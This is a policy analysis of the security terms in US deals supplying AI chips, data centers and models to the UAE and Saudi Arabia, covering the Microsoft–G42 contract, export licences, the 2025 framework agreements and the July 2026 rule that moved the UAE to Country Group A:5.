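# Security terms in the Gulf AI data center deals, and whether they could govern access for rival governments

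## What the Gulf deals grant, and the concepts needed to judge them

Since 2024 the United States and several American companies have agreed to supply the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia with processors for running advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, data centers to house the processors, and use of the models themselves. In return the two Gulf states and their companies have accepted security terms, chiefly the removal of Chinese hardware, limits on who runs and uses the data centers, and rules on who holds the models. The largest project, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, could at full capacity draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

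Anyone who drafts such terms or judges whether they work needs to know what a supplier state can provide, under what conditions, and what it can take back if the relationship deteriorates. The answer depends heavily on what is being supplied. For example, a supplier can close a customer's account in minutes but cannot recall a file that somebody has copied.

### The main parties

- BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.
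- Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips at issue, including its Blackwell series.
- Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud service, put $1.5 billion into G42 in April 2024 and gained a board seat for its president, Brad Smith, as Fortune reported in *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).
- OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the intended user of Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus.
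- G42 is the Abu Dhabi AI company at the centre of the UAE deals. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it.
- Core42 is G42's cloud subsidiary. It sells Emirati customers a platform that runs on top of Azure, according to Microsoft (2024).
- MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company for AI. G42 helped to found it in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoun heads it too, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.
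- Humain is the Saudi AI company that began work in 2025. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns it and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, writes Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a survey of the Gulf deals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### Chips, weights and data centers

The AI models these deals concern consist mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. During training, thousands of chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model performs well enough. Running the model afterwards means loading the finished weights onto chips and computing an answer to each request. Training a leading model costs an enormous amount, but the resulting weights fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement.

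Advanced AI chips, which perform many calculations in parallel, can both train models and run them. A data center that runs a chatbot for Emirati ministries could therefore also train a new model if it had enough chips.

Chip counts are hard to compare because each generation is much faster than the last. Microsoft (2025) gives its own UAE licences in "equivalents" of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The licences covered 21,500 equivalents under the Biden administration and a further 60,400 under the Trump administration. The Trump-era licences were for GB300s, a Blackwell model, so they covered far fewer than 60,400 actual chips. They also covered less computing power than the 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department later allowed G42.

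The industry usually measures data centers by their electrical power. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimated that 35,000 Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, or 350,000 per gigawatt. Its earlier analysis, *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, estimated that a five-gigawatt campus could hold up to 2.5 million chips, or up to 500,000 per gigawatt. Chavez's figure for Stargate UAE, about 100,000 GB300s for a full gigawatt, is far lower than both and would better fit the 200 megawatts due to open first.

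Several parties can share control of one data center. One may own the building and its power supply, another may own the chips, an operator may handle daily operations, and a cloud company may run the software that assigns customers' work to chips. In the Microsoft–G42 arrangement, as Chavez describes it, G42 owns and operates the data center infrastructure while Microsoft operates the Azure cloud inside it. A security term that applies to "the data center" without specifying which of these roles it covers may bind the wrong company.

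### Why the Gulf needed permission

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular export, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to it, such as limits on who may use the chips. Under its published policy, BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of denial, which means that the exporter should expect a refusal unless it can make a special case, and others case by case, which leaves the outcome open. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, a generation behind Blackwell, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

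Whether an exporter needs a licence depends partly on the destination. BIS sorts countries into Country Groups, and a country can belong to more than one. The D groups each reflect a particular concern. D:4 is about missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Squire Patton Boggs's *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* describes A:5 as the group that receives the most favourable treatment under the regulations.

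The Gulf came under the chip controls through these lists. Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* dates the licence requirement to 17 November 2023, and it reached well beyond China. The UAE was in D:4, one of the groups it covered, and chip sales to Saudi Arabia also needed approval, so neither country could buy Nvidia's best chips without US consent. Just Security traced US bargaining power in the 2025 Gulf deals to this earlier restriction.

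In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5 through the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Chips bound for the country still generally need a licence, but those going to approved entities do not. These entities include the UAE's government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies. The exemption also removes a way to impose security conditions on these shipments, because such conditions are attached to licences. Just Security noted that the earlier limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centers were licence conditions.

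Those limits reflect the main American worry, that someone other than the UAE might use the chips. G42 had Huawei equipment in its data centers and investments in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance. It told the CSIS researchers, who visited in late 2024, that it had scrapped the equipment and sold the shares. The researchers were not wholly convinced, citing reports that the shares had passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun oversaw. Emirati officials spoke of decoupling from China in AI while keeping their wider economic ties. China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023.

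A more technical problem would remain even if the partner were sincere. Chips can be used remotely, so their computing power can go to China while the hardware stays where the licence requires. Customs inspections and serial number counts would miss this. A critic quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) asked about the hardware, "thousands of miles away in the desert, how much control do you have?"

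### Four kinds of access

The supplier's remaining control depends on what the recipient holds. There are roughly four kinds of access to AI, and each leaves the supplier with less to withdraw than the one before.

With API access, the recipient's users send requests over a network to machines the provider controls and get back only the model's answers. The provider keeps the weights and can monitor the traffic, refuse certain requests, or cut off a customer or a whole country at short notice. It cannot take back answers it has already given, including any the recipient has saved to train its own model.

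A provider can also place the weights in the recipient's territory and run them there on machines it controls. The user may notice no difference. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. When these models run in G42's buildings, they run inside an enclave that Microsoft operates. Microsoft could stop the service, erase the weights and withdraw its staff, but it doesn't control the buildings, the electricity supply or the police. Just Security raised the possibility that a Gulf government might try to seize the chips. Theft of the weights could be harder to notice, and CSIS warned that hosting them abroad increases this risk, particularly where a data center's security is weak. Erasing the provider's copy achieves little if the weights have already been stolen.

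A recipient that owns its chips, by contrast, can choose to run a model that its developer has published for anyone to download, a model it has trained itself, or the work of paying tenants. Humain's planned "AI factories" are the clearest Gulf case. Chavez expects Humain to own and operate the whole installation, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. Licence conditions can forbid certain uses, but if the owner breaks them, the supplier's main recourse is to withhold the next shipment, since the chips already delivered keep working. That threat is stronger against a country that wants to stay near the front of the field, and so has to keep buying newer chips, than against one that is content with what it has.

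Once the recipient has a copy of the weights, the supplier cannot withdraw access. It can do little more than refuse updates and wait for newer models to make the copy obsolete. According to Chavez, OpenAI and other American firms expect to supply and operate the models in Stargate UAE, so the UAE could use them without having a copy. Weights are of little use without chips, so having both is more serious than having either alone. A state that already owns a large stock of chips and then obtains the weights of a leading model, by agreement or by theft, can run the model without the supplier.

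Real projects do not always fit one kind. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the data center directory of the research group Epoch AI, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. If OpenAI controls the machines in practice, the arrangement resembles Microsoft's enclave. If G42 does, OpenAI's weights would be on hardware that a foreign state's company owns and runs. Chavez found in October 2025 that the details of operational governance were still pending, and those details determine which arrangement applies far more than who owns the chips.

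The recipient can also pull back from a deal. Just Security noted that a dissatisfied Gulf government could freeze its payments or return to Chinese suppliers. Drafters can expect leverage to shift during a deal, with the supplier having the most before it ships the chips.

### From announcement to operation

The large chip figures in the Gulf deals mean different things depending on whether the chips have been announced, licensed, delivered or switched on. In May 2025, the press reported that the UAE would buy up to 500,000 chips a year. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) records that the licences issued that November covered up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain. By July 2026, according to Just Security, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42.

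Construction also lags behind the announcements. In late November 2026, Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE as under construction, with no capacity in operation and the first 200 megawatts projected for December. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so the entry is poor evidence of what the site holds today. After Iranian attacks on data centers in the Gulf, officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus's planned capacity across the country, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Companies are still making deals in the region. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes a new set of agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi.

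The table starts with the Microsoft–G42 deal. The joint campus announcement comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42, alongside a contract on security | Fortune |
| September 2024 | Washington approves advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE | Chavez |
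| September 2024 | The United States designates the UAE a Major Defense Partner | Federal Register |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of controls on chips and weights | Just Security, May 2025 |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration abandons the diffusion rule days before it takes effect | Just Security, May 2025 |
| May 2025 | The US and UAE presidents unveil the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus and its one-gigawatt first phase | U.S. Department of Commerce |
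| May 2025 | Humain announces deals with Nvidia and Amazon Web Services | Chavez |
| September 2025 | Microsoft obtains licences for another 60,400 A100-equivalents in the UAE | Microsoft |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain | Soliman |
| December 2025 | Humain receives at least some Blackwell chips | Just Security, July 2026 |
| January 2026 | BIS moves H200 sales to China to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
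| March 2026 | Iranian attacks damage two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain | The Straits Times |
| April 2026 | Iran's armed forces name Stargate UAE as a potential target | The Straits Times |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that the chip licence requirement follows companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau wherever they operate | Wise |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS moves the UAE to A:5 and exempts approved entities from chip licences | Federal Register |
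| 11 September 2026 | Reuters reports that the UAE will probably disperse the later phases of the campus | The Straits Times |
| 3 November 2026 | DigiTimes reports OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government use | Lee |
| December 2026 | Projected opening of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts | Epoch AI |

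## Setting terms through a company contract: Microsoft and G42

The earliest security terms in the Gulf deals came from a contract that Microsoft and G42 announced in April 2024. At the time, the United States had no agreement with the UAE on transferring AI technology and no rule restricting the export of model weights. The companies wrote their own terms in consultation with both governments.

### The investment

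Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a board seat for Brad Smith. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, according to Microsoft's announcement. The companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers in the region. On the board, Smith can question G42's plans, but he probably can't block them, because Sheikh Tahnoun controls the company.

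G42 gained the use of advanced chips that it could not freely buy. It could use and resell Azure services that ran on them in Microsoft's UAE data center, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*.

Microsoft stood to recover much of its investment through G42's payments for Azure, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf*. Microsoft also wanted a partner for selling cloud services in Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East. G42 executives told CSIS that they had originally sought a partnership without Microsoft's money. Microsoft's leaders decided to invest after seeing G42's plans for a data center in Kenya.

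The New York Times reported that the Biden administration largely orchestrated the deal, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) quotes White House adviser Tarun Chhabra calling the deal a "positive development" because Microsoft was replacing Huawei.

### Whom the agreement binds

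Microsoft and G42 put the security terms in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA). Despite the name, neither the US nor the UAE government is a party. In November 2025 Microsoft described the agreement as a binding framework "between two private companies", developed in close consultation with both governments. The Abu Dhabi Media Office also mentions only consultation with the governments.

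The name seems to come from the companies' promises. Each had to give its home government security assurances, according to *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, a May 2024 Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. Raimondo said that US officials had received extensive briefings and were comfortable with the agreement. Smith called the provisions for her approval "informal".

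If G42 breaks a promise, normally only the parties to the contract can enforce it, unless the contract gives that right to someone else. The IGAA may give it to the US government, but nobody has said so publicly. If it doesn't, the government would have to press Microsoft to act or use its separate powers over exports.

A contract with G42 also doesn't automatically bind the companies around it. Khazna, which builds Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE, is a G42 company, but CSIS found that the state telecoms company e& owned 40% of it as of 2021. In February 2024, e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei that covered data centers, among other things. G42's promise to stop using Huawei equipment would not by itself stop e& from buying it. A similar contract should name the affiliates, landlords and network suppliers it covers and require the partner to bind them too.

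### What is public about the terms

Neither company appears to have published the IGAA. Most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with Microsoft executives and US officials in the weeks after the announcement.

| Subject | Reported term | Not public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese equipment | G42 stops using Huawei telecoms equipment | The deadline, and which affiliates must comply | The New York Times |
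| Surveillance | G42 may not use the technology for surveillance | The definition of surveillance | The New York Times |
| Other governments and militaries | G42 asks permission before sharing its technology with them | The grounds for refusal | The New York Times |
| Audit | Microsoft may audit G42's use of its technology | How often it does so, and who sees the results | The New York Times |
| Customers | G42 checks who is using Microsoft's technology and stops Chinese firms from training models with it | The definition of a Chinese firm | Free Malaysia Today |
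| Changes in US law | G42 complies with US rules as they evolve | Whether its duties loosen when the rules do | Free Malaysia Today |
| Breach | Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London | The amounts, and what triggers them | Free Malaysia Today |
| General standards | Both companies meet or exceed US standards on security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI | Which standards apply | Microsoft |

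The surveillance ban is probably the hardest of these to enforce. As national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun is the official most likely to want surveillance tools, and he also controls the company that has promised not to provide them. Encryption may also limit what Microsoft can see. G42 executives told CSIS that Core42's software encrypts all data on the joint platform, so that a foreign government that obtained it through the cloud provider could not read it. If Microsoft can't read the data either, its auditors may have to rely on customer records and patterns of use.

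G42 gave the CSIS researchers documents listing its security controls. The controls included more than 100 measures from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and extra checks on customers who train the most advanced models. CSIS thought many of the controls were standard for a commercial data center and could not tell whether they would stop a hostile state. A G42 executive complained that the company was losing customers because of compliance, since they could go to competitors with looser controls. The executive wanted the US government to apply the same requirements to companies everywhere.

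### Two phases

Microsoft and G42 divided the deal into two phases. The first covered cloud services, with Microsoft keeping control of the chips and models. Raimondo said the April agreement did not authorise the transfer of either. The second phase could include exports of chips and, more controversially, model weights. Smith told Reuters in May that this phase had no firm timetable, and The Circuit's *Second Thoughts* (2024) described the talks that month as being at an early stage.

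The licence requirement for chips did not cover model weights, so the contract and Raimondo's informal approval would have been the main restraints on sending weights to G42. The abandoned diffusion rule would have added controls on weights.

Smith acknowledged that the companies had not settled how to protect the weights. Nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and he thought promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with restricted entry.

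Splitting the deal into phases was sensible because Microsoft could watch how G42 behaved before handing over anything it could not take back. But the companies published no test for moving to the second phase, so outsiders could not tell what G42 had to prove, or whether commercial pressure might move the deal forward before G42 had proved it.

### Objections in Congress

The contract did not need approval from Congress, and several senior members were unhappy about it. In May 2024 Senator Marco Rubio, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, said he had "serious concerns" about the Commerce Department's safeguards. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing.

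On 10 July McCaul and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), they objected that the transfer of sensitive technology was moving quickly without clear regulations. They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls. They also noted that the UAE's president had recently discussed cooperation on AI in Beijing.

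McCaul and Moolenaar asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments across the US intelligence agencies, to examine G42's Chinese ties. They wanted the results before any technology, services or research went to the company. They also asked for much stronger safeguards in the second phase and a briefing before it began.

They did not ask Microsoft to abandon the deal. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024), issued the next day, granted that the partnership could be "very positive for America". The committee worried that it might become a backdoor for US technology to reach China.

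Microsoft replied that it was working closely with the government and that national security remained a principal priority (Alper and Bing, 2024, *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal*). A White House spokesperson said the administration had kept lawmakers informed of the risks and that Sullivan looked forward to further discussion. Both replies were brief, and neither addressed the claim about G42's current ties or promised the intelligence assessment.

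Chhabra, speaking two weeks earlier, had compared the deal with a future in which Huawei supplied the UAE, while McCaul and Moolenaar compared it with waiting until the intelligence agencies had checked G42. Both arguments have some force, because replacing Huawei removes one route for Chinese espionage but also puts more valuable American technology within reach of any Chinese contacts that G42 still has.

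Microsoft later wrote that it had consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the IGAA and had adapted the agreement in response, but it did not say how. Microsoft's account is compatible with McCaul's complaint, which was about the executive branch.

### The export licence

The Commerce Department approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE in September 2024, about two months after the letter. The approval became public only in December, through Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*. Microsoft and the department declined to comment, so the known conditions come from anonymous sources:

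- Microsoft must keep out personnel from countries in Group D:5, which includes China, and anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special export restrictions.
- The restrictions cover people physically in China, the Chinese government, and personnel of any organisation headquartered in China.
- Microsoft must also keep out individuals under US Treasury sanctions.
- Nobody may use the facility or its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries.

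These summaries don't make clear whether the restrictions cover a Chinese citizen who works for an Emirati firm in Abu Dhabi, who is from a D:5 country but is neither in China nor employed by a Chinese organisation. They also don't make clear whether "access to the facility" means entering the building or logging in remotely. Axios reported a ban on training models for people from D:5 countries but mentioned no ban on running finished models for them. The licence itself may answer these questions, and the next licence should answer them.

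The contract gave Microsoft a claim against G42, and the licence added government enforcement, which the contract appears to lack. A company that breaks an export licence condition breaks US law, so BIS could penalise Microsoft without waiting for a private lawsuit. G42's compliance documents also listed a licence requirement to notify BIS of any noncompliance.

### The deal since 2024

Microsoft used its Biden-era licences to bring A100, H100 and H200 chips into the UAE. The Trump-era licences of September 2025 raised its approved total almost fourfold, to 81,900 A100-equivalents. Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported the new shipment as more than 60,000 chips, but Microsoft's figure was in A100-equivalents. Microsoft said the new licences were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards" but did not describe the safeguards.

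Microsoft's financial commitment has also grown. It expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including more than $10 billion on data centers and cloud infrastructure. Its stake in G42 accounts for only about a tenth of the total. The Abu Dhabi government has become a major customer too. In March 2025, with Sheikh Tahnoun present, it signed a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a cloud system to run public services (Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement, 2025).

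Microsoft's November 2025 account of the partnership doesn't mention the two phases. The chips arrived, but Microsoft kept control of them. There is no public sign that Microsoft has given G42 the weights of a leading American model. Microsoft says it has built "a strong compliance infrastructure" to implement the IGAA, but it reports no audit findings or penalties.

That month Smith also argued that G42 should get its own chips. He told Semafor that Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE before its licences came through (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025). G42 was then still waiting for approval, and Smith said, "The day should come when G42 gets its own license applications approved." The Commerce Department authorised G42's chips within weeks, in November.

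The partnership has so far survived a change of US administration and a war. According to The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*, Smith thanked Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, for the 2025 licences and also credited Microsoft's earlier relationship with Rubio, by then Secretary of State. In September 2026 Smith still held the board seat. Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026) reports him saying that Microsoft would invest more than $10 billion across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, despite the Iranian attacks on data centers. Microsoft is also working with Humain and Qatar's Qai but doesn't plan to invest in either, so the combination of a stake and a board seat remains specific to G42.

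### How well the contract works as an instrument

A contract can set terms that the law does not yet require. Microsoft and G42 agreed on customer checks when US regulators had only proposed a similar rule. They could also set terms for G42's conduct, such as the ban on surveillance, in more detail than a general regulation could. The contract has also outlasted the diffusion rule. Stability matters to the recipient too. Emirati officials told CSIS that constantly changing US export requirements made cooperation very difficult.

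Microsoft also has its own good reasons to prevent theft. A stolen model could cost it or the model's developer a great deal, and a leak to China would endanger Microsoft's future export licences. But this does not guarantee that Microsoft can prevent theft. A month before the deal, a US review board sharply criticised the company over a hack in which Chinese attackers obtained senior officials' data. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, cited Microsoft's security failures in arguing that BIS should monitor the partnership strictly.

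Microsoft's interests align less well with the government's when the problem is a paying customer. If G42 sold computing power to a front for a Chinese company, Microsoft would earn money from the sale unless it investigated. Punishing G42 would reduce the value of Microsoft's stake in it and antagonise the company that builds Microsoft's data centers. It could also anger Abu Dhabi's government, which buys Microsoft's cloud services. Smith's position makes this conflict unusually clear, since he is president of Microsoft, which audits G42, and a director of G42. None of this shows that Microsoft has been lenient, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking.

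The known remedies are also better suited to commercial disputes than to security breaches. London arbitration spares Microsoft from relying on Emirati courts, and Microsoft said it could seize G42's assets in many countries, which is a serious threat to a company with international ambitions. But arbitration is usually private and slow, and a payment to Microsoft would not retrieve stolen weights or undo the training of a Chinese model. Suspending G42's access to Azure would be faster and would probably hurt G42's business more, because G42 has moved its essential systems there. Whether the IGAA lets Microsoft do this is not public.

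These remedies would be weaker against a rival government. They work on G42 because it wants American technology, accepted an American director and has assets abroad. A Chinese state-backed company might refuse an American audit, and its government could forbid it to pay a penalty. A supplier would have to rely mainly on what it could switch off itself.

For a partner such as the UAE, most of the contract's weaknesses are fixable. The supplier state could require the company to send it every audit report, keep anyone with a seat on the partner's board out of enforcement decisions, and publish the terms with sensitive technical details removed. It could also copy the most important promises into the export licence, so that breaking them would be an offence as well as a breach of contract. This has become harder with G42, because the July 2026 rule exempted its chips from licensing. Freifeld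 (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked that rule to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy.

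## Setting terms through government agreements and export rules: the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025 the US government began to set terms directly with the Gulf states, after earlier working mainly through Microsoft. It made a framework agreement with each state and licensed shipments to named companies. In July 2026 it wrote a rule that exempted the main Emirati buyers from needing licences. The rule changed more than the two agreements had, because the licences had carried most of the security conditions.

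### The US–UAE framework of May 2025

The two governments announced the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's four-paragraph announcement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, refers to "a set of joint commitments" for protecting critical technologies but doesn't list them. The United States would help launch the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, which would meet "robust US security standards". The two sides would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and within 30 days they would set up a working group to carry out and monitor the plan.

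The governments therefore put off nearly everything that a drafter would want to copy. Anonymous sources told Reuters that the working group would later settle the security requirements and the definition of an advanced AI chip (Malay Mail, 2025). The definition matters because the draft set its quotas in numbers of chips, and the sources thought it could cover Blackwell chips or their faster successor, Rubin. Unlike a cap on total computing power, a quota counted in chips allows more computing power with each new generation.

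The draft was much more specific about quantities. The UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, at least until 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, and American companies building data centers in the UAE would share the rest. The United States had earlier planned to approve only about 100,000 a year for the whole country, according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025).

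In return, the UAE promised investment. The May draft required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built at home. By October, Bloomberg was reporting that the UAE would instead match the value of its chip shipments with investment, dollar for dollar. The UAE had separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, without dividing the sum into projects. That pledge is large enough that the UAE could probably meet the matching term with money it would have spent anyway, unless the agreement defines which investments count. Neither government appears to have published the text.

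Some Trump officials thought that the United States had received too little in return for the fivefold increase, particularly on China, and that the accord lacked sufficiently detailed security conditions. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended the policy, saying it "boxes China out of the Middle East".

Huawei had offered customers in the UAE a few thousand older-generation chips, plus remote access to better systems in China. Sacks and his allies saw this as a reason to move quickly, while other officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei could not really compete. If those officials were right, the United States could have held out for detailed security terms with little risk of losing the UAE to a Chinese supplier.

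### The US–Saudi partnership of November 2025

Saudi Arabia got its agreement six months later, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), lists an AI memorandum of understanding among much larger items, including a defence agreement, future deliveries of F-35 fighters, nearly 300 tanks and a declaration on civil nuclear energy. The crown prince raised the Saudi investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. On AI security, the fact sheet states only the aim of "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence".

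Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed what seems to be the same agreement under another name. Their joint statement, *The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership* (2025), covers chip supply, data center construction, AI applications, training and investment. It refers to "shared security commitments" without naming any. It is vaguer than the Emirati announcement because it includes no chip numbers and no mention of a working group.

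According to the public statement, the Saudi data centers are to serve "local, regional, and global demand" for AI and cloud computing. A host that plans to sell worldwide needs a rule about which customers it may accept, but the statement contains none.

### The licences of autumn 2025

The first chips approved under the UAE framework were for American companies. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American operators in the UAE, including Oracle. G42 received none in this round. Bloomberg called these the first permits for Nvidia chips to the UAE since Trump took office. Microsoft also claimed its September licences were the first, so the two accounts may describe the same round.

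The US licensed American operators first, which kept the chips with companies that US authorities can punish at home. This also matched what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Congress a few weeks after the May visit, that allies could buy chips if approved American companies ran the data center and its cloud.

On 19 November the department also approved sales to G42 and Humain themselves. Under the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement said BIS was "engaging with" both companies about these requirements and would monitor compliance. It does not make clear whether BIS had finished writing the requirements when it announced the approvals.

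The department did not publish them. G42 announced that its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical and compliance controls, would govern the chips, and that the controls had approval under BIS guidelines. While it waited, the company had been promoting its security frameworks in Washington. A spokesperson said they were built to "meet and exceed license conditions", according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Semafor thought G42 could offer few further improvements because its protocols already met industry standards.

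Much of the design of G42's conditions may therefore have come from G42 itself. This is a sensible starting point because the company knows its systems best, but BIS would still have to test whether the controls worked. Less is public about Humain's terms.

Investment seems to have influenced the timing of the UAE's licences more than security did. The October approvals followed concrete Emirati plans for matching investment. Just Security noted reports that the department approved sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its pledges. American officials could ask whether the money had arrived each time a new licence was needed.

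### Chips promised and chips approved

The November licences were small beside the figures that had drawn the headlines.

| Recipient | Reported or announced figure | Approved on 19 November 2025 | Approved as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 | 35% of one year's figure |
| UAE as a whole | 500,000 a year | Up to 35,000 for G42; the number for American operators is not public | 7% of one year's figure, from G42's licence alone |
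| Humain | Up to 600,000 over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States | Up to 35,000 | 6% of the full figure |

If the UAE draft ran from 2025 to 2027, G42 could expect 300,000 chips, and its licence covered less than 12% of them. The UAE's overall share is higher than the table suggests, because the American operators' licences also count towards the 500,000.

Humain's figure, from a company announcement (HUMAIN, 2025), includes chips for data centers in the United States, where Humain would need no export licence. The 35,000 chips therefore cover more than 6% of what Humain wants to install in Saudi Arabia, but the exact share can't be calculated because the company did not say how it would divide the total.

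Delivery also took time. Arabian Business reported that Humain had its first chips within weeks. But the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed only in May 2026 that a first batch had reached his country, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

The word "equivalent" in the November approvals lets a company buy a different mix of chips while the cap on computing power stays roughly fixed, provided the licence explains how to count one type of chip against another. The public statement does not explain this.

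### What the July 2026 rule changed

Two months after the ambassador's announcement, BIS removed the cap on G42. The rule made the UAE a favoured destination but excluded chips from part of that benefit.

The export regulations require a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but BIS enforces that requirement only for certain destinations and companies, according to the Federal Register notice. The destinations are those in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in A:5 or A:6. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country.

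Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would have ended the license requirement for chips across the whole country, so BIS wrote a special provision to keep it. The exemption for approved entities applies only if the company that finally receives the chips and every end user are on the approved list.

The rule also makes some recipients eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets trusted recipients obtain certain sensitive goods, including some military items, without an individual licence. STA has its own conditions on eligibility, notification and record-keeping.

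| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | STA | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
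| Other companies | No | No | Not applicable |

The government's approval doesn't cover state-owned companies or contractors, so a ministry can receive chips directly but can't use its approval to supply a state energy company. Surprisingly, the rule lets the UAE's armed forces buy advanced chips from American exporters indefinitely and without a licence, whereas G42 must ask permission under its Microsoft contract before sharing Microsoft's technology with a military.

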